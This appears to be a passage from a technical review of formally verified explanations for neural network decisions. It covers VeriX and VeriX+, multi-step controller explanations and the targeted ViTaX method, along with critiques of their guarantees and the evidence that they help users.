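The results were stronger for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Wu and colleagues gave a convolutional MNIST network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the color images and converting them to grayscale. They scored each measure by its AUROC, which for subset size is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a larger subset than a random digit. Subset size had an AUROC of 93% for the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs,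 both higher than the confidence baseline.

Digits on a black background are easy to tell from photographs, though, and counting black pixels might work about as well. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use for formal explanations, not to outperform the best detectors. VeriX+ also needs a full search for each image, while the confidence score takes no computation beyond the prediction itself.

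The proof adds little here, because it guarantees that the subset is sufficient but not that a large subset indicates a problem with the prediction. An unproven estimate of the size might be just as useful. Whether the empty subset is sufficient may be the most practical signal, since checking this takes only one robustness test. On the adversarially trained network, the empty subset was sufficient for 52% of correct predictions on ordinary images and 2% of wrong ones.

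### Estimating an aircraft's position

*VeriX* explains a network that helps an aircraft stay on a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then shrinks the rest to 27 × 54 gray pixels. The network uses these 1,458 pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline.

The output is a number instead of a class, so sufficiency needs a different condition. A subset is sufficient if, for every allowed change to the free pixels,

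|new estimate − original estimate| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable change. The rest of the search works as before.

The paper shows six pictures with ε = 0.05, and in all of them the network's estimate was within 0.2 meters of the true distance. The fixed pixels mark the centerline and the more distant line at the edge of the taxiway. In some pictures they also cover empty pavement at the bottom, which the authors attribute to the network checking whether the centerline is there.

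According to the paper, these explanations suggest that modest changes, such as a change of brightness in different weather, will not compromise taxiing. The certificate doesn't support that, because it only covers changes to the free pixels, and weather would brighten or darken the fixed ones too. It would cover a brightness change across the whole picture only if the empty subset were sufficient. The certificate also keeps the estimate close to the original estimate, not to the aircraft's true position, so it would preserve a mistake in the original.

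### Controllers that act over many steps

A robot's controller makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what the robot senses next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* extends sufficient subsets to whole runs of such decisions. An explanation fixes some features at each step and guarantees that the network repeats every action in the run for any values of the free features that the transition rules allow. These rules describe how one state can follow another.

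The direct approach joins copies of the network, one per step, into a single large network. Explaining eight steps then requires verifying a network eight times as large with eight times as many inputs, and verification time can grow exponentially with network size. Explaining each step separately avoids the larger network and still gives a valid guarantee, but it fixes more features than necessary.

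In GridWorld, one of the paper's two benchmarks, explaining several steps together can take fewer features than explaining each one separately. An agent moves through a 10 × 10 grid towards a target. It senses its own two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and any obstacles in four directions. Suppose the four coordinates are enough to determine each move. Explaining eight steps separately would then fix 32 features. Explaining them together would fix only the four coordinates at the first step, because the target never moves and the agent's position after each move follows from its previous position and the move.

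The paper's incremental method uses these rules without copying the network:

1. Fix every feature at every step.
2. Free as many features as possible at the first step while the first action stays the same.
3. Move to the second step and do the same for the second action, using the transition rules to work out what the features fixed at the first step imply.
4. Continue to the end of the run.

Each query needs only one copy of the network, because the earlier actions are already guaranteed and the later states are still completely fixed.

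This order also avoids a loophole in the paper's definition. Fixing the agent's position at steps 1 and 2 guarantees the first action regardless of how the network works, since only one move connects the two positions. The action would then be explained by its result. The incremental method prevents this because it checks each action using only the states up to that point.

A second method finds the smallest explanation by collecting contrastive subsets and computing a hitting set. It first looks for changes that could alter a single action, then works backwards to check whether the rules allow them. If no earlier state could lead to a change, the method discards it. For example, moving the target might change the third action. Since the target can't move during a run, the change has to start at step 1, so the contrastive subset includes the target's coordinate at all three steps.

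The second benchmark, TurtleBot, is a wheeled robot with seven distance sensors and readings for the angle and distance to its target. The team trained small networks for both benchmarks and explained 931 GridWorld runs of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot runs of up to 8 steps. They allowed three hours per step. The averages in the table cover only the runs that each method solved.

| Method | GridWorld: features | GridWorld: time | GridWorld: solved | TurtleBot: features | TurtleBot: time | TurtleBot: solved |
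|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, joined networks | 33 | 304 s | 98% | 6 | 1,084 s | 91% |
| Each step separately | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% | 24 | 1 s | 100% |
| Minimal, incremental | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% | 6 | 764 s | 97% |
| Minimum, joined networks | 14 | 405 s | 30% | 6 | 2,228 s | 27% |
| Minimum, working backwards | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 97% |

Working backwards made minimum explanations practical for most runs. One explanation of an eight-step GridWorld run fixes only five of the 64 features: some of the location readings at the start and one sensor at step 6.

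The GridWorld explanation sizes for the two minimum methods are hard to reconcile. With joined networks, the largest explanation had 32 features, while the backwards method never returned more than 16. Two methods that find the smallest explanation must agree on its size for the same run. The backwards method failed on only a few runs, so either every explanation with more than 16 features came from those runs, or the methods were solving slightly different problems.

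The team also had LIME and SHAP pick as many features as the smallest explanation contained, then checked whether those features were sufficient. For single steps, between 2% and 23% of the selections were sufficient. For runs of two or more steps, at most about 2% were. The test is demanding because a set of the smallest possible size fails if even one feature is wrong.

The certificate assumes that the transition rules are accurate. For TurtleBot, every step except possibly the last is a turn, and the rules treat each turn as exactly 30 degrees, so that every distance reading passes unchanged to the next sensor. The guarantee does not cover the less precise turns of a real robot.

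### Explanations aimed at one class

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* gives the example of a network that is closest to confusing a stop sign with "no passing", although confusing it with a 60 km/h sign would be far more dangerous. Its tool, ViTaX, lets the user choose a target, which is the wrong class they are concerned about.

ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly the target's score responds to each of them. It then uses binary search to find the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by up to ε without the target catching up with the original class. If A is this set of features, the guarantee is

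lowest score of the original class > highest score of the target, when only the features in A vary.

The features in A can vary, unlike those in a sufficient subset, which are fixed. ViTaX guarantees that even if these sensitive features change, the network will not score the target above the original class. Its explanations shrink as ε grows because fewer features can safely vary when each can change more.

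In the three-input network from earlier sections, suppose B is the target and free features take their full range. If the ranking were 2, 1, 3, ViTaX would return {2}, because the decision holds when x2 varies alone but not when x1 varies with it. Fixing x2 would not guarantee the decision. ViTaX's ranking would also be arbitrary here, because B's score is always 0.5. The ranking ignores features that matter only by lowering the original class's score.

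In the paper's experiments, the guarantee excludes only the target, so the network could still switch to a third class.

The case studies are visual. For a "straight ahead" sign with a left or right arrow as the target, ViTaX highlights the side where the target's arrowhead would appear. For a handwritten 4 with 9 as the target, it highlights the gap at the top that would close to form a 9. For a taxiing network, it highlights nearby lines for small shifts in the output and features farther ahead for larger shifts.

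The next table compares ViTaX with VeriX and an adapted version of Anchors on 100 correctly classified images per dataset. Fidelity measures how far the worst change to the chosen features pushes the network towards the target class. For "target avoided", the team kept the chosen features, replaced the others with features from images of the target class, and counted how often the network did not switch to that class.

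| Dataset | Method | Fidelity | Target avoided | Features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ViTaX | 0.56 | 97% | 121 | 12 s |
| MNIST | VeriX | 0.16 | 99% | 472 | 700 s |
| MNIST | Anchors, adapted | 0.11 | 94% | 42 | 4 s |
| GTSRB | ViTaX | 0.78 | 70% | 31 | 47 s |
| GTSRB | VeriX | 0.10 | 93% | 765 | 1,536 s |
| GTSRB | Anchors, adapted | 0.57 | 56% | 75 | 9 s |

The paper treats fewer features as better for every method, but ViTaX counts the features that are allowed to vary, while VeriX counts those held fixed. ViTaX's 121 pixels on MNIST leave 663 fixed, and a longer list would be a stronger guarantee rather than a worse explanation. The fidelity measure also favors ViTaX, which chooses features for their effect on the target class. ViTaX is faster, at about ten queries for an MNIST image, but its guarantee is narrower because it considers only one rival class, while VeriX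 checks every pixel against all of them.

For its largest networks, ViTaX uses a solver called CP-Star, for which the paper cites a work on probabilistic robustness analysis. On a smaller MNIST network, CP-Star certified an average of 130.3 features, compared with 129.7 for an exact solver, which finds the longest safe list for a given ranking. So if both solvers ran on the same images, CP-Star must have accepted at least one unsafe list.

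### Whether certified subsets help people

A limited search found no controlled user studies of certified subsets. The evidence that these subsets help people comes from researchers inspecting examples themselves and from proxy measures such as subset size, fidelity and error detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on size as a measure of quality, and suggest human evaluation as future work. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* also calls for studies with domain experts.

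Inspecting a subset can mislead even when its certificate is correct. For one 30 mph sign, VeriX returned 276 pixels and VeriX+ returned 117, nearly all around the number. Wu and colleagues say the smaller explanation makes more sense, but both explain the same decision by the same network, and the difference comes from the search. A subset may therefore look sensible more because the search used a good traversal order than because the network is sensible.

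People do not always prefer shorter explanations. *Explainable agency* (2024) asked people to rate simplified and full explanations of predictions, though these were not certified subsets. They rated their understanding of the prediction at 5.73 with the simplified version and 5.84 with the full one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rated the full version higher for sufficient detail, at 5.89 against 5.51.

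Certified subsets for images are rarely short. VeriX+ subsets averaged from 13% of the pixels on one MNIST network to 54% on one CIFAR-10 network. Readers can't keep 500 pixels in mind, so they have to judge the overall shape, much as with a saliency map. Subsets are easier to read when each feature has a meaning, as in a subset of four congressional votes. For a film review that begins "one of the more intelligent children's movies", the VeriX+ subset contained only "intelligent" and "movies", although the other words could move only a short distance in the embedding space.

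The counterexamples may be more helpful than the subset itself. *VeriX* often includes black background pixels in its explanations of digits, which looks odd without the counterexamples to show what those pixels rule out. For a handwritten 1, the paper colors the fixed pixels according to whether their counterexamples turn the image into an 8, a 5 or a 2. It also proposes a color map that shows how much each pixel can change before it has to stay fixed, so the user doesn't have to choose one value of ε in advance.

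Even a short, readable subset does not show how the network combines its features. Suppose the three-input network computed the smaller of x2 and x3 instead of ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1). At (1,1,1), both versions output A, and over the full range both have the same minimal subsets, {1} and {2,3}. But at (0, 0.7, 0.7), the original gives A a score of 0.4 and outputs B, while the new version gives A a score of 0.7 and outputs A. Knowing every minimal subset for the decision at (1,1,1) is therefore not enough to predict the decision at (0, 0.7, 0.7).
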